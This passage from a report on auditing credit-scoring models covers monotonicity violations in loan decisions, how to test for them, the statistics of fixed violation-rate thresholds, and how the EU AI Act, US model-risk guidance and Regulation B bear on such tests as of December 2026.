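| Rule | Applicants tested | Violations | Upper limit (95%) | Possible violations in a million applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer late payments | 30,000 | 0 | 0.010% | 100 |
| Higher income | 30,000 | 12 | 0.065% | 650 |
| Aged 62 or over | none | none possible | 0% | 0 |

The zero in the last row applies only if no other part of the decision process uses age, so the bank should check that too.

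The report should also give the results for each group, the largest drop in score, the search settings and the exact version of the model. The version matters because retraining can change the violation rate a lot, so a bank that retrains its model every month has to repeat the tests each time. A design that guarantees monotonicity has an advantage because the guarantee holds after any retraining that keeps the constraints.

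The 12 violations in the table are only 0.04% of the applicants tested, but they prove that the model breaks a hard rule. The bank should retrain it with a monotonicity constraint on income and then measure accuracy again.

#### When requirements conflict

A constraint may make predictions worse. In Koklev's experiments, the loss in predictive performance was negligible on the two large consumer datasets, so a lender with similar data has little reason to refuse the constraint. A large loss, like the one on the Polish bankruptcy data, is a reason to ask whether the rule is right. If the rule is only the lender's own expectation, the lender can reclassify it as soft and record why. If the rule is a legal duty, the lender has to accept the worse predictions or use a different model.

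Two reasonable rules can also conflict. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another have high incomes, and the rest have low incomes. The bank wants a model that uses only income, never favours a lower income, and approves the same share of both groups. A model that meets the first two conditions can approve everyone, nobody, or only people with high incomes. The last option approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, so approval rates are equal only if the model approves everyone or nobody, and further training can't change that.

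The bank has to decide in advance which requirement takes priority. Averaging the scores would only hide that decision.

#### Checking each refusal

The bank can also check individual refusals before sending them. For each one, it runs the model on worse versions of the same application, with a lower income, more debt or more late payments. If the model would approve any of these, the refusal violates monotonicity, and a loan officer should review it.

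With ten constrained features and 20 worse values for each, checking one refusal takes 200 extra runs of the classifier. If the bank refuses half of its million applicants, that is 100 million runs a year, which is practical for boosted trees but expensive for a language model. The check misses violations that appear only when several features change together, but it protects the individual applicant, which a low average violation rate can't do.

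### The case for and against a fixed threshold

A regulator could require every lending model to have a violation rate below a fixed limit, such as 0.1%. Developers would know the standard before they began and couldn't choose a lenient one after seeing the results. Buyers could compare products, and an inspector could enforce the limit without judging every model from scratch.

With a fixed number, evaluators can also plan the test. Suppose the upper limit of the 95% interval must be below 0.1%. With 3,000 tests, a model passes only if it has no violations. A model with a true rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, would fail 78% of the time. With 30,000 tests, a model can have up to 20 violations and still pass. The model with a true rate of 0.05% would then pass about 92% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.1% would pass less than 4% of the time.

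The main argument against a fixed threshold is that the same violation rate can mean different things, because it depends on the population, the changes tried and how often the axiom applies. If the axiom rarely applies, as with strong unanimity in committee elections, a rule can pass even if it breaks the axiom every time it applies. A developer who can choose the population can also lower the rate by picking one that produces few violations.

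Developers can also pass by trying repeatedly. If a model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 3.5% chance of passing, a developer who trains 20 such models and tests each on a fresh sample has about an even chance that at least one passes. A threshold therefore needs a limit on attempts, or at least a public count of them.

Requiring zero violations isn't always possible, because some axioms conflict. This is one reason to judge voting rules by their average behaviour. But a loan model can satisfy monotonicity on every input, so a lender can't use such conflicts to excuse violations of it.

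The objections rule out a single threshold for every axiom and use, but not thresholds for particular tests. For soft rules, a regulator or buyer could fix the threshold together with the population, the changes to try, the number of tests and the groups to report separately. For hard rules, the standard should be no known violations, because a tolerated rate of 0.1% would permit 1,000 breaches of a legal duty in a million decisions. The evidence should include a guarantee where a suitable design exists and a documented search for violations where it doesn't.

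### What EU and US rules required in December 2026

The main EU and US rules for lending models don't require developers to run axiom tests or report a satisfaction degree, but some impose duties that such tests could help check.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists among these systems that assess the creditworthiness of individual people, except those used to detect financial fraud.

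*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. The provider must state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. "Consistently" here refers to performance over time, so a model could meet that consistency requirement while refusing some applicants because their incomes were too high, provided its accuracy stayed the same.

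Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies". A lawyer could argue that this covers monotonicity violations, but the article does not specify a test for them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness.

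Article 9 is more useful for a tester. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test high-risk systems before they go on the market, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The remaining risk must also be acceptable. The article lets providers choose the metrics and thresholds, so a provider could include a monotonicity violation rate among its metrics, with a threshold of 0.1%, or it could use only AUC.

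In December 2026, these duties did not yet apply to credit models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since July, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for changing the Act.

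Older systems get a further exemption. If a private lender starts using a credit model before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only if the model's design changes significantly on or after that date. A bank that keeps the design largely the same could therefore use an untested model for years after the rules begin to apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

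Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, so axiom tests could become part of official practice. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that their social choice framework could provide formally grounded audit metrics for existing regulation. Somebody would still have to turn the axioms into a test procedure with a stated population and number of checks.

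#### US guidance on model risk

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes good practice for testing a model before use, having independent experts challenge it, and monitoring it once it is in use.

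Much of the validation described in the banking guidance compares a model's outputs with what later happened, such as whether borrowers repaid. Like accuracy, this comparison is made one output at a time, so it can miss monotonicity violations. Under the guidance, banks should also assess whether a model's design and assumptions are sound, and they could include axiom tests in that assessment. Each bank may set its own performance thresholds.

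The guidance says that it sets no enforceable standards and that regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so a language model that compared loan applications would fall outside it. The agencies say that a bank's general risk management should guide the controls for such systems.

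#### US lending law

Binding duties come from Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Several requirements in the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* resemble cross-profile axioms, because they concern what happens when one fact about an applicant changes:

- Lenders may not consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, apart from exceptions in other laws.
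- They must generally judge married and unmarried applicants by the same standards.
- They may not discount income just because it comes from part-time work or a pension.
- If a credit scoring system uses age, it must treat applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones.

The age rule is the most precise. If a scorecard gives points for age, older applicants must get at least as many as the most favoured younger group. Suppose it gives 10 points to people under 30, 25 to those from 30 to 61, and 20 to those aged 62 or over. The oldest group gets fewer points than the middle one, so the scorecard breaks the rule, even if age predicts repayment perfectly.

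In a more complicated model, the effect of age can differ from one applicant to the next. To test such a model, one can take an application from someone aged 62 or over, change the age to every value from 18 to 61, and check that none of these 44 versions gets a better result. The regulation's commentary refers in places to older applicants "as a class", so it is unclear whether the model has to pass this test for every one of them. It would be safer for a lender to require that it does.

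Regulation B does not require this or any other axiom test. This part of it also does not require monotonicity in income, debt or late payments, although *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* describes regulation as imposing monotonicity in credit scoring.

Changing one fact at a time can also miss unequal treatment. A model that doesn't use sex as an input always passes a test that changes only sex, but it may still treat men and women differently through related inputs, such as occupation. Finding this requires comparing results between groups of real applicants.

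The law used to give lenders more reason to make that comparison. Under the "effects test", also called disparate impact, a lending policy could be illegal if it harmed a protected group and had no legitimate business justification, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule eliminating the test from 21 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The current text of Regulation B still forbids using neutral-looking criteria as proxies for protected characteristics, but only if the lender designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis.

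The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued over the change on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' side. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls theirs the second suit against the rule. If the courts restore the effects test, lenders will again have a federal reason under Regulation B to compare outcomes between groups, and a perfect score on tests that change one fact at a time will not be enough.
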